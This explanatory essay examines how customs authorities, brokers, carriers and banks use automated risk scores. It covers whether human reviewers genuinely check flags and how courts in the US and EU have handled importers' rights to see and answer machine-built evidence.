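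*posterior odds = prior odds × (share of correct flags upheld ÷ share of wrong flags upheld)*

Prior odds are the odds before review, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, so the posterior odds are 0.141 × 2.25, or about 0.318. Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds converts them to a share, which is 0.318 ÷ 1.318, or 24.1%.

The same rule applies to the software. Before it flags anything, the odds that a shipment is illicit are 1 to 99. The software flags 70% of illicit shipments and 5% of lawful ones, a ratio of 14, so a flag raises the odds to 14 to 99, or about 0.141. In this example, the software does much more than the officers to separate illicit goods from lawful ones, but the officers still help.

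A rubber-stamp reviewer is just as likely to uphold a wrong flag as a correct one, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1. This is true of an officer who confirms every flag and of one who overturns half of them by tossing a coin.

| Reviewer | Correct flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Ratio | Detentions that are right | Flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 700 | 4,950 | 1 | 12.4% | 0% |
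| Overturns half at random | 350 | 2,475 | 1 | 12.4% | 50% |
| Upholds 90% of correct flags and 40% of wrong ones | 630 | 1,980 | 2.25 | 24.1% | 54% |
| Upholds 9% of correct flags and 4% of wrong ones | 63 | 198 | 2.25 | 24.1% | 95% |

An override rate alone doesn't prove that review is real, because a reviewer who tosses a coin can overturn about the same share of flags as a careful one. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests override frequency as one possible performance measure. If customs made it a target, busy officers could meet it by rejecting flags at random.

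A very low override rate can be informative if customs knows how accurate the software is. DLA Piper points out that if reviewers almost never override a system, it may be excellent or they may rely on it too much. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could fit either explanation.

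In the customs example, most flags are wrong. If officers overturned only 0.58% of all flags, the rate at which Polish advisers changed job seekers' categories, they would overturn about 33. Even if all 33 were wrong, the share of detentions that were correct would rise only from 12.4% to 12.5%.

Customs needs to know both percentages as well as the ratio. The reviewer in the last row of the table has the same ratio as the careful one but releases 637 of the 700 illicit shipments that the software found. A ratio can also fall below 1, for example if an inspector takes bribes to clear smugglers and treats everyone else strictly.

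Real review may still not be good enough. The careful officers reject most of the wrong flags, but about three in four of their detentions are mistakes. For half of the detentions to be right, officers would have to uphold correct flags at about seven times the rate of wrong ones. If they upheld 90% of correct flags, they could uphold only about 13% of wrong ones, which would be hard to do in 45 seconds.

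Like Green, the EDPS thinks an organisation shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. By that standard, this software shouldn't propose detentions, though it could still help choose which goods to examine quickly.

### Testing the reviewers

Time logs are the easiest test. The EDPS recommends measuring operators' average reaction time, but an average of 45 seconds can result from very different ways of working. Officers might spend ten seconds on each of 5,000 flags and about five minutes on each of the other 650. That could be sensible if the 5,000 were obvious mistakes, but it would be worrying if the officers had confirmed them all. Customs should therefore compare times for confirmed and rejected flags and record which documents the officer opened. An officer who confirms an origin flag in three seconds without opening the parts list has not reviewed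 it. A long time is weaker evidence, because the officer may have been doing something else.

In a blind second review, another officer judges the same shipment without seeing the flag or the first officer's decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel method from a sequential one, in which the second person checks the first person's decision and may simply agree with it. If the second officers regularly clear goods that the first officers detain, the flag may be influencing the first officers too much.

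Simple agreement between officers is a poor measure of quality, since two officers who confirm everything always agree. Two officers who each perform like the careful reviewer and make their mistakes independently would agree on about 56% of flags, compared with about 50% if both overturned the same share of flags at random. Customs would need a large sample to tell the two pairs apart, and even then it wouldn't know which officer was right when they disagreed.

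Seeded errors avoid that problem because customs knows the answer in advance. It can take closed cases like those suited to a pre-launch trial, change the names and dates, attach flags, and mix them into the officers' normal work. The EDPS recommends such tests if they don't harm operators' performance or affect individuals, so a test file must never delay a real importer's goods. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

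The test needs correct flags as well as wrong ones, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also needs enough of both to limit the effect of chance. Suppose an officer upholds 18 of 20 correct flags and 8 of 20 wrong ones. The officer upheld correct flags 2.25 times as often as wrong ones, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.9. With 100 of each and the same rates, the range narrows to about 1.8 to 2.9. Test files also have a practical limit, because if an officer asks the importer for production records, someone at customs has to play the importer and supply them.

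The most direct evidence comes from real cases, including a random sample of the flags that officers reject. The careful officers reject 3,040 flags, of which 70 are correct, so about 2.3% of the rejected shipments are illicit, compared with 24.1% of the detained ones. If the officers rejected flags at random, 12.4% of the shipments in each group would be illicit.

The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. For decisions about origin, customs would have to investigate the sampled shipments as well as reread the logs. If customs also records which officer handled each flag, it can eventually tell whether one officer is much worse than the rest.

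### Hiding the machine's analysis

Canada tries to keep visa officers independent of its application-sorting software by not showing them the software's analysis. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used the software for some visitor visa applications since 2018, starting with those from China and India. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the software can find a routine applicant eligible but never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. When it finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks for security and criminal problems and makes the final decision. Other applications go to officers for a full assessment.

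*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's official impact assessment of this system. According to the assessment, officers will not know the rules that sort the applications or receive any information about the system's analysis. They can still reconsider an applicant's eligibility if they find something relevant.

When people apply for work permits from inside Canada, however, IRCC shows officers the sorting result in a spreadsheet, along with key facts from the application. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) says the spreadsheet presents the result neutrally. The user manual tells officers that the groups don't indicate risk, and officers are trained not to let the result influence them. IRCC also monitors whether officers find the same applicants eligible as the tool does. But because officers can see the result, agreement could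 mean that the tool is right or that officers are following it.

Withholding the analysis is a stronger safeguard than telling officers to ignore it. If a customs officer didn't know that the lamps had scored 87, the officer would have to base any detention on their own reading of the papers. Customs could then compare that decision with the software's output and get a blind second opinion as part of normal work. IRCC also checks its system by having officers fully review some applications that the software would approve. This works best if the officers can't tell which applications those are.

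Keeping the result secret is hard, though, because an officer who receives a visa application without an automatic finding of eligibility may guess that the software didn't consider it routine. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account, suggests that officers who know an application's tier might be swayed by it.

Customs would have a bigger problem, because officers who received only flagged shipments would know that every one had been flagged. To hide this, customs would have to mix in unflagged shipments. If it added as many unflagged shipments as flagged ones, the ten officers would have only 22 seconds per shipment.

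Officers would also lose useful information. Software may have detected that a factory ships three times as many lamps as its machines can make. Without that finding, an officer may see nothing wrong and not ask for production records. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers the reasoning behind a decision, which is hard to reconcile with the Canadian approach. Hidden analysis is also harder to correct. If the software misreads a comma in the price, an officer may release the lamps without learning of the mistake, and the software may flag the next shipment for the same reason.

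In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their applications. The records they can obtain don't clearly show whether automated sorting was used. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But an officer who never saw the software's analysis can't explain why it put an application in a particular group.

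Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each application. If so, some officers may decide independently of the software but still have too little time to assess the evidence.

Customs could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having the officer record an opinion based on the file, then see the facts behind the flag and make a final decision. The EDPS describes a similar practice in radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Reviewing in two steps takes longer, so customs might use it only for detentions and penalties.

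If customs saved both answers, it could also measure how the analysis affected its officers. Suppose that in a test with 100 wrongly flagged shipments, officers chose to release 70 before seeing the analysis but only 60 afterwards. The analysis would have led them to wrongly detain ten more shipments. Customs would then have to check whether it also helped the same officers catch more illicit shipments, and decide whether that was worth the extra mistakes.

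## Can a trader answer a case built by a machine?

A careful officer can catch some of the software's mistakes, but often only the importer can explain why an honest shipment looks suspicious. To do so, the importer needs to know what customs alleges, what evidence it has, how it reasoned from that evidence and which rule it applied. If customs sends a letter that reports only an "elevated origin risk" for the lamps, the importer learns none of this and cannot challenge any of it.

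- **The allegation.** Production records would disprove a claim that the lamps arrived in Vietnam already finished. A claim that the Vietnamese factory did too little work on them calls for a legal argument.
- **The evidence.** If customs relies on a shipping record, the importer may be able to show that it belongs to another company with a similar name.
- **The reasoning.** Customs may have calculated that the factory could not make as many lamps as it shipped. The importer can point out that the factory runs two shifts, but only after seeing that customs assumed one.
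- **The rule.** Customs and the importer may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much work counts as a substantial transformation.

### Pencils from the Philippines

The leading American case on withheld evidence is *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of International Trade. In February 2018 a competitor accused Royal Brush, a pencil importer, of sending Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid antidumping duties, the extra duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. A customs attaché visited the Philippine supplier and took photographs that the attaché believed showed repacked Chinese pencils. After a second visit, customs calculated that the supplier could not have made all the pencils that American importers had bought from it.

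Customs gave Royal Brush both reports but blacked out the photographs and the capacity figures as confidential business information. It also refused to accept evidence against the second report, saying the report contained no new facts. In May 2019 it found that Royal Brush had evaded the duties.

The Court of International Trade ordered customs to summarise what it had blacked out. Customs replaced the photographs with descriptions such as "photo of sign" and "photo of a different sign", and the figures with the word "number". The trade court accepted this, but the Federal Circuit held that customs had violated due process by relying on facts it had kept from the importer, Royal Brush. Royal Brush did not have to prove that seeing those facts would have changed the result. The Federal Circuit ordered customs to disclose the figures and photographs and to give Royal Brush a chance to rebut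 them.

Customs had argued that it could not reveal trade secrets because no statute or regulation provided for a protective order, which lets named people read confidential material but forbids them to share it. The court replied that customs could issue such orders on its own authority, and that the lack of a regulation could not override a constitutional right.

An importer can win the right to see the evidence and still be unable to recover the duty. Before Royal Brush won, Customs had already made the duties final on all five shipments and charged antidumping duties on two, and the company had not protested in time. The Court of International Trade later ruled that an importer must seek relief from such duties through a timely protest, according to a subsequent opinion on FindLaw.

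Customs did change its practice. In a plywood case, it acknowledged that its handling of confidential evidence had been inconsistent with *Royal Brush*, Trade Law Daily (2024) reported. The court sent the case back at the government's request in *American Pacific Plywood, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In March, U.S. Customs and Border Protection issued a new rule, *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024). Customs has issued protective orders in evasion investigations since 17 April 2024, according to International Trade Insights' *Customs to Allow Administrative Protective Orders in EAPA Investigations* (2024). These orders give the parties' representatives access to confidential evidence, International Trade Today's *CBP Adds APO Process for EAPA Investigations* (2024) explains.

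### The value of a hearing before the bill

*Royal Brush* concerned the evidence for a final finding, but customs can act much earlier. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, it must take "interim measures" within 90 days of opening an investigation if it reasonably suspects evasion. It can demand cash deposits to cover the extra duties, and importers have often learned of the investigation only when the demand arrived.

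Judges have become less tolerant of this. In June 2024, a judge rejected a complaint from the importer Phoenix Metal because it did not describe the company's harm specifically enough, but left room for a better case, according to International Trade Today's *CIT Says Plaintiff May Possibly Establish Due Process Claim* (2024). In *Superior Commercial Solutions, LLC v. United States* (2025), the Court of International Trade held that the customs rule on notice was unlawful. Customs had taken 140 days to tell an importer of quartz countertops about the allegation, and announced deposits of 371.47% at the same time. The court upheld the finding of evasion but barred the extra duties on goods that had entered after the date the investigation should have begun.

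The most detailed ruling is the Court of International Trade's *ICON EV LLC v. United States* (2026), about electric golf carts that customs suspected of coming from China through Vietnam. It applies the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976. In *Mathews*, the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this, because he could respond in writing beforehand, have a full hearing later and recover any benefits he should have received. To decide how much process someone is due, courts weigh:

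1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an added safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

ICON's survival was at stake, since it faced deposits of 519.23% and had evidence that they would bankrupt it within a month. The judge, Jane Restani, thought a mistake was quite likely. Customs had relied on answers that ICON gave before the investigation opened, without letting it fill the gaps. Customs also treated separately shipped parts as suspicious, although the duty orders excluded certain parts that arrived on separate bills of lading. A hearing would have added little work, because customs had to consider ICON's further evidence before its final decision anyway.

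Restani barred customs from demanding the deposits until it held a hearing, and delayed the order by six days to give customs time to hold one. When the Court of International Trade refused to dismiss the case in May, it noted that customs had not held a hearing. An appeal reached the Federal Circuit that month, according to Justia's *ICON EV LLC v. US* (2026). The order was still in force in August, when the Court of International Trade let ICON's competitors join part of the case. Restani's ruling was preliminary, and she found only that ICON would probably win.

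The same test can apply to human review of an origin finding. In every 10,000 shipments, the imaginary false-origin tool flags 400 with false origin claims and 950 with honest ones. Suppose customs plans to charge extra duty on all 1,350. A wrong bill does $20,000 of damage that a refund won't repair, clearing a false claim loses $50,000 in duty, and each review costs $500. The table compares an officer who studies the factory's records with one who clears half of the flagged shipments at random.

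| | Studies the records | Clears half at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shipments cleared | 475 | 475 |
| False shipments cleared | 40 | 200 |
| Damage avoided | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Duty lost | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Cost of reviews | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Net benefit | $6.8 million | –$1.2 million |

Courts don't calculate like this, but under the second factor in *Mathews* they consider the value of an added safeguard, and a reviewer who can't tell honest shipments from false ones adds none. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs the factory's records, which usually come from the importer, and the importer won't know which records to send until customs discloses its case. In many origin disputes, disclosure and a written reply may therefore do more good than a second officer who looks at the same score.

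The test helps an importer less against a short examination, because the importer has less at stake. It may not help at all against a poor rating that affects only next year's shipments. Restani accepted that importers have no property interest in future imports, though they probably have one in the correct duty on goods that have already arrived.

### A score or a vendor's data as evidence

*Royal Brush* involved people with cameras, not AI, but its principle covers any fact that customs relies on. International Trade Insights expects the principle to matter in other customs enforcement, such as cases about forced labour. How it applies to a risk score depends on how customs uses the score.

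If a score of 87 leads customs to send an investigator to the lamp factory, and the investigator finds no moulding machines, customs can base its case on the visit. It would then have to disclose what the investigator saw, but probably not the score. In *Royal Brush*, the Federal Circuit likewise did not require customs to disclose some of the other blacked-out material, such as invoice details, because the importer had not shown that customs relied on it.

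If customs cites the score as proof of Chinese origin, the importer has a strong argument for seeing the basis for it. The number 87 alone is about as useful as "photo of sign", so the importer would need at least the data about its own shipments and an explanation of what the score measures. Even that may not be enough, because nobody can redo a neural network's calculation without the network, whereas anyone with the figures could redo the calculation of the pencil factory's capacity. No customs case seems to have settled whether the importer's experts may test the model.

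Data from private vendors raise a similar problem because vendors define transshipment differently. Of the estimates the White House reviewed, Exiger's was about $75 billion a year, while the broadest, from Altana, another supply-chain data company, was $303 billion. If a vendor's label such as "China-linked" appeared in the lamp importer's file, the importer would need the vendor's definition to answer it.

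A vendor may refuse to disclose its method because it is a trade secret. The company that rated the Houston teachers withheld its source code and methodology for this reason, as Lyons and colleagues recount, but the teachers still won. A protective order could keep a customs vendor's method confidential while it is examined. Courts may also be sceptical of blanket secrecy. In *In re US* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that the U.S. International Trade Commission, which conducts trade investigations, could not treat every response to its questionnaires as confidential, though that ruling rests on a statute that does not govern customs vendors.

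The right to see evidence has exceptions. Courts have allowed the government to withhold state secrets and national security information, so an agency that classified its model could keep much of it hidden. The right may not apply either when an agency makes a general rule. In 1933 the Supreme Court let a commission keep manufacturers' costs secret when the commission helped set a new duty on sodium nitrite for all importers. A decision to treat Vietnam as a high-risk country looks more like that duty than like a finding against one company. The lamp importer might therefore see the evidence about its own factory but have no right to see why every Vietnamese factory starts with extra points.

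Even with full disclosure, a pattern would not be proof. The quartz importer in *Superior* admitted that about a third of its shipments from one supplier contained Chinese slabs. The court thought this alone would not justify treating all of them as Chinese. But the Vietnamese suppliers had given false information and withdrawn their consent to inspections, so customs could lawfully assume that every shipment was Chinese. An honest importer can lose in the same way if its supplier won't cooperate.

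### The right to be heard in the EU

In Rotterdam, the lamp company would normally get a chance to reply before customs sent the bill. Article 22 of the present Union Customs Code requires customs to communicate the grounds for an adverse decision in advance and let the person respond, usually within 30 days. Article 29 extends this to decisions that nobody applied for, such as a duty bill. Customs can skip this step when:

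- the decision is a binding ruling on a tariff code or on origin
- a tariff quota has run out
- a threat to safety, health, the environment or consumers requires it
- the decision only carries out an earlier one on which the person could respond
- a hearing would prejudice an investigation into fraud.

The European Commission has added a few narrower exceptions. One covers customs orders, based on an early risk analysis, not to load a container or air cargo bound for the EU.

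The fraud exception matters most for origin. Advance warning could lead a dishonest factory to destroy records or invent new ones. Once customs has the lamps and the documents, though, the importer's reply seems less likely to damage the investigation.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Sopropé*, a Portuguese customs case from 2008, that the right to be heard is a general principle, so it applies even where a statute does not mention it. In *Ispas*, a Romanian tax case from 2017, it added that people can ask for the documents in their file that the authority considered, unless a public interest justifies withholding them.

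The EU remedy is weaker than the American one. In *Kamino*, a 2014 dispute over the tariff code for garden pavilions, the EU Court of Justice accepted that a hearing after the decision can be enough if the importer can get the bill suspended until then. It also held that a missing hearing invalidates a decision only if the outcome could otherwise have been different. Royal Brush did not have to show that the outcome could have been different, and an importer who has never seen the score may find it hard to do so.

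The Commission's 2023 proposal for the new customs code kept the right to be heard with much the same exceptions, and the general principle applies in any case. The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* (2026), also lets traders request binding decisions on tariff codes, origin and value. The lamp company could use one to settle the legal question before a model flags it, but the decision would protect the company only if the factory worked as the company had described. If the authority misses its deadline, the new code treats the application as refused, which gives the applicant no grounds to answer.

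### Air passengers and credit scores

The Court of Justice has considered opaque software more directly in cases about individuals. The 2022 case *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) concerned a directive under which authorities search air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the records with databases and criteria that officials set in advance. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five in six of the people it flagged were false hits.

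The directive already required a person to review each hit. The Court held that reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and that authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention. One reason was that the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court also reasoned that when nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, a reviewer can't check it properly and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, especially if the passenger suspects discrimination.

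The Court was more cautious about disclosure. While authorities are handling a case, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, but need not see the criteria themselves. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

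*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the credit company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see. National law could not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

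The lamp company can't invoke the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because only individuals have it. The ban on self-learning systems doesn't directly apply either, because it comes from the Court's interpretation of a directive about passengers, and the new customs code explicitly allows AI in risk analysis. But the Court also relied on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects companies too. If customs raised the lamps' duty because of a score that nobody could explain, the company could argue that no court could review the bill properly. This argument can apply to decisions about goods because it doesn't depend on privacy or dignity.

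The argument would be weaker against an inspection, because a wrongly flagged container is usually delayed, while the police may question a wrongly flagged passenger.

### Patterns that no person can see

AI systems can find patterns that no officer would notice in millions of records. Sometimes these patterns point to something an officer can check. If a model links the lamp importer to a Chinese exporter through a shared address, the officer can look up the address without needing to understand how the model found the link.

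A machine's case is harder to check when the pattern itself is the evidence. Suppose the model flags a shipment because 400 of its features, taken together, resemble those of past frauds, though no single feature means much. The officer can confirm that the weight, route and price are correct, but not that the combination indicates fraud. The model's explanation may not help, because a short explanation has to leave out most of the features.

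The European Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Unitrading* (2014). A Dutch importer had declared a load of garlic as Pakistani. An American customs laboratory analysed samples and concluded that the garlic was very probably Chinese, but would not reveal the comparison data behind its result. The Court held that Dutch customs could still use the result as evidence, as long as the importer had an effective way to contest it under national law. This is less generous to importers than *Royal Brush*, and a customs authority could cite it to defend a vendor's score. But an importer can at least ask another laboratory to test the same garlic, whereas to test a score independently, the importer's expert would need access to the model or to a second model that is just as good.

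A reviewer can judge the model's reliability without understanding its patterns if customs has tested it on shipments of known origin and counted the errors separately for companies like the importer's. For example, testing might show that an improved tool still flags 80% of shipments with false declarations but only 1% of those with honest ones.

| | New Chinese-owned factories | All other factories | Total |
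|---|---|---|---|
| False shipments | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| False shipments flagged | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Honest shipments | 800 | 8,700 | 9,500 |
| Honest shipments flagged | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 94% | 81% |

An officer who knew only the total would give the flag on the lamps too much weight. For this factory, the chance that the origin is false is 67%.

The importer's own evidence can outweigh that. Suppose nine in ten honest factories can produce consistent wage, electricity and production records, while one in ten cheats can forge them. The records then multiply the odds of a false origin by one-ninth, from 2 to about 0.22, which is a chance of about 18%. The officer doesn't need to verify the pattern because the records are better evidence.

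So review can work even when no human can understand the pattern, as long as somebody has measured the model's errors and the importer has facts to offer. It fails if customs treats the score as conclusive, or if nobody knows the error rate for similar companies. An importer whose supplier has closed down may also have no facts to offer. Requiring customs to find a checkable fact before it imposes a bill would protect such importers, but would let some real cheats escape when the pattern was right and their paperwork was flawless. The requirement seems justified for a higher duty or a penalty, but it is not justified for a brief inspection, since the inspection is how customs finds the facts.

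### Whether disclosure helps evaders

Authorities reply that explaining a score teaches people how to beat it. If smugglers learned that the software rated importers as low-risk after 20 clean shipments, they would send 20 clean shipments before smuggling anything. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold enforcement techniques when disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people break the law.

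The government made a related argument in ICON's case, that early notice would let importers hide evidence and change their practices. Restani thought the facts contradicted this, because customs had already asked ICON for information and then used gaps in its answers against it. That reply works when the importer already knows customs is interested, but it wouldn't help an importer who demanded a warning before a surprise inspection.

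The danger also depends on what customs reveals. Disclosing thresholds and weights helps every smuggler, while disclosing the facts about one shipment mostly helps the company that shipped it. Some criteria, such as a suspicious route, are easy to evade. Production capacity is harder to fake, because a factory that has to look capable of making 60,000 lamps a month needs machines and workers, so customs could disclose that it checks capacity and lose little.

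A smuggler with 50 small companies could still work out much of the model by comparing the reasons given for each detention. The explanations that help honest importers most also carry the greatest risk. Lyons and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result without describing the model's inner workings. An honest importer who reads "With a different supplier of loudspeakers, the score would have been 40" knows to explain the choice of supplier, but a dishonest importer could use the same information to decide what to change.

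Protective orders are the most established compromise. They let the importer's lawyer read a competitor's figures or a model's criteria, but not pass them on. However, the lawyer may not understand what they show. The factory's owner would recognise the machine in a blurred photograph at once, but isn't allowed to see the photograph. A small importer may not be able to afford the lawyer, let alone an expert to test the software.

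Customs could reduce this problem by giving the importer a usable summary as well. For example, it could write, "Your supplier can make 20,000 lamps a month, and customs records show sales of 60,000." The importer can answer that claim, and it doesn't reveal a threshold or identify a competitor. A court could also appoint its own expert to run the model with corrected data and report whether the result changes. That would suit a dispute over a large penalty better than one over a single container.

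Customs can avoid most of the conflict by using the score only to choose where to look, and then proving its case with ordinary evidence that it discloses. The importer would have a case to answer, and the criteria could stay secret. But this would also hide any unfairness in how customs chooses whom to investigate. If the software flagged every Chinese-owned factory for investigation but not equally risky ones with other owners, each importer would see only the evidence from its own investigation. An independent reviewer with access to all the flags would have to look for such bias.

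## When a company, not a customs authority, makes the decision

Importers' rights to see and answer the evidence apply to decisions by customs. But a company often stops the goods before customs has decided anything. A broker can refuse to file the declaration, a carrier can return or destroy a parcel, and a bank can decline the payment. The duties to give notice, reasons and a hearing come mostly from public law, which binds governments but generally not these companies.

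Seth Poston, who runs an outdoor goods company in Kentucky, had this problem in September 2025, as Hurt reported in *How tariffs have made clearing goods for customs a headache for UPS*. Four of his packages, which contained archery quivers with aluminium parts, got stuck at a UPS hub. He had paid the tariffs in advance, and he said he immediately filled in the extra form UPS requested. His account representative then received a notice that UPS was destroying three of the packages, worth about $6,000 in total. Poston also expected to lose a large customer.

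UPS said it can return a package after three attempts to contact the customer, or dispose of it if nobody responds. It told Fox Business that the shipper pays for returns (*UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues*). Poston said he had responded. Because UPS made the decision, he had no customs ruling to protest.

Software decides which packages need manual work, though nothing in these accounts shows that it chose to destroy any. In March 2025 UPS cleared 21% of 13,000 packages a day without manual work, and in September it cleared 90% of 112,000, according to Supply Chain Dive. The number needing manual work rose only from about 10,300 to 11,200 a day, while the total grew more than eightfold. Those remaining cases could be difficult. One seller in Germany told Hurt that she had waited on hold for hours and never obtained the pesticide form that UPS wanted for her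 wooden ornaments.

### A tariff code from an unlicensed platform

Under American law, only a licensed customs broker may conduct "customs business" for someone else. Under the eCFR's *Customs Brokers*, this includes classifying and valuing goods and preparing documents for customs, even if another person signs and files them.

On 16 January 2026 customs applied this rule to AI in ruling HQ H350722. The case concerned an unlicensed foreign online platform that connected importers with brokers. Importers could enter a product's name, material and use, and an AI tool would suggest tariff codes. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, customs allowed suggestions of up to six digits as general information unconnected to a particular import. If the tool gave eight or ten digits to customers who had hired a broker through the platform,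 the company would be directing how to prepare the entry, which requires a licence.

The six-digit limit makes some sense because American duty rates depend on the later digits. But it doesn't reserve the hardest questions for brokers. Lamps and loudspeakers have codes that differ in the first four digits, so an unlicensed tool is allowed to suggest whether the lamp importer's product is a lamp or a loudspeaker.

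Customs also objected to a tool that read shipping documents and filled in entry forms. Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026) explains that an unlicensed company can't decide what data belong on an entry, whether a person or software extracts the data. Importers and brokers must sign powers of attorney directly with each other, so importers at least know who is acting for them. Finn's *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (2026) explains that a classification tool might avoid the licence requirement if it gives only general guidance, stays separate from brokers' services and carries a meaningful disclaimer.

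The ruling concerned an unlicensed company and didn't settle how much work a licensed broker may leave to the same software, so Diaz Trade Law goes further than the ruling when it concludes that AI cannot replace American brokers. Importers also need no licence to handle their own customs business, so the lamp company could classify its goods with its own software and file the entry without a broker checking it.

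### What a broker's licence guarantees

Licensed brokers must exercise "responsible supervision and control". The regulations define this as the supervision needed to conduct customs business properly, including making sure employees provide substantially the same quality of service as the broker must. An individual must pass an exam to get a licence, but a corporation needs only one licensed officer.

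A 2022 rule requires firms to employ enough licensed brokers for the complexity of the work and the skills of the staff, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Customs Broker Regulations Changes Include National Permits, New Requirements*. The rule sets no ratio. Customs may consider a firm's training, instructions, volume of business, "reject rate" (the share of its filings that customs rejects) and how often a licensed broker audits employees' work, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The rule sets no minimum frequency for these audits.

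These rules assume that the broker supervises people. The National Customs Brokers & Forwarders Association of America wants customs to ask who directs and supervises a filing, not which tools were used, according to International Trade Today's *NCBFAA Says AI a 'Natural Evolution,' Brokers Should Maintain Central Role* (2026). The association accepts that automation needs continuous monitoring and that it doesn't reduce a broker's legal responsibility. An Australian brokers' body, IFCBAA (2026), likewise says that AI should support professional judgement and that licensed brokers should remain accountable. Both groups have an interest in keeping work for licence holders.

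A licence doesn't ensure that a licensed person reads each entry. Even one minute on each of UPS's 112,000 daily packages would take about 233 people working eight-hour shifts. At that scale, supervisors have to rely on checking samples and investigating odd results. The reject rate is a poor measure of how well this works, because it includes only the mistakes that customs notices. If software gives the lamps a code with too high a duty, customs may accept the entry and the importer will overpay.

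Licensing makes someone answerable for errors, and it also gives brokers a good reason to watch their software, because customs can fine them and suspend or revoke their licences. That reason is strongest for errors that cost the government money. An importer's main protection against overpaying is that the broker wants to keep it as a client.

Importers can't pass their responsibility to a broker. At the Dallas summit, customs told brokers to question their clients and understand the cargo, but warned importers not to rely on brokers alone, Mondaq reported. If a broker's software picks the wrong code, the importer can at least protest once customs has made the duty final. If the broker refuses to file, the importer has to find another broker or file the entry itself.

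### From a similar name to a stopped payment

Banks have to avoid dealing with people and companies under government sanctions, so they screen payments. Suppose the lamp importer pays its Vietnamese factory, whose name resembles that of a sanctioned company. Procedures vary, but the payment would typically go through these steps:

1. Software compares the names and addresses in the payment with government sanctions lists, and often with the bank's own list of suspects.
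2. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the payment and raises an alert, which is a kind of flag.
3. An analyst compares other details, such as the factory's address and owners, and either closes the alert or escalates it.
4. A specialist compliance team investigates escalated alerts and may ask the importer for documents.
5. The bank releases the payment or refuses it. If it concludes that the factory really is the sanctioned company, it usually has to freeze the money and report the match.

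The first step causes many of the problems. A common method, edit distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) gives the example of "NPC International". "NVC International", a different company, is one replacement away, which over 17 characters is a similarity of 1 − 1/17, or 94%. "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, takes 12 changes and scores 29%. Spelling out abbreviations first would help match "N.P.C. Int'l" to "NPC International", but a bank that wants to catch unusual spellings generally has to set a low similarity threshold and accept many false alerts.

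Allen and Hatfield, who work at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models do better. They compared 2,756 pairs of names or addresses, many of them difficult cases written with another model's help. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best traditional method and detected 11% more true matches. But they were more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain cases. The pairs did not come from live payments, but today's models are considerably stronger than the ones tested.

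Figures on live alerts are rougher. Biometric Update's *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem*, a trade-press article on money-laundering screening, describes a 95% false-positive rate as one the industry has long tolerated. At that rate, 950 of every 1,000 alerts are false. If language models cut false alerts by 92% in live use too, 76 of those 950 would remain. That reduction would probably help honest traders more than a better appeals process, because most of them would never have a payment stopped.

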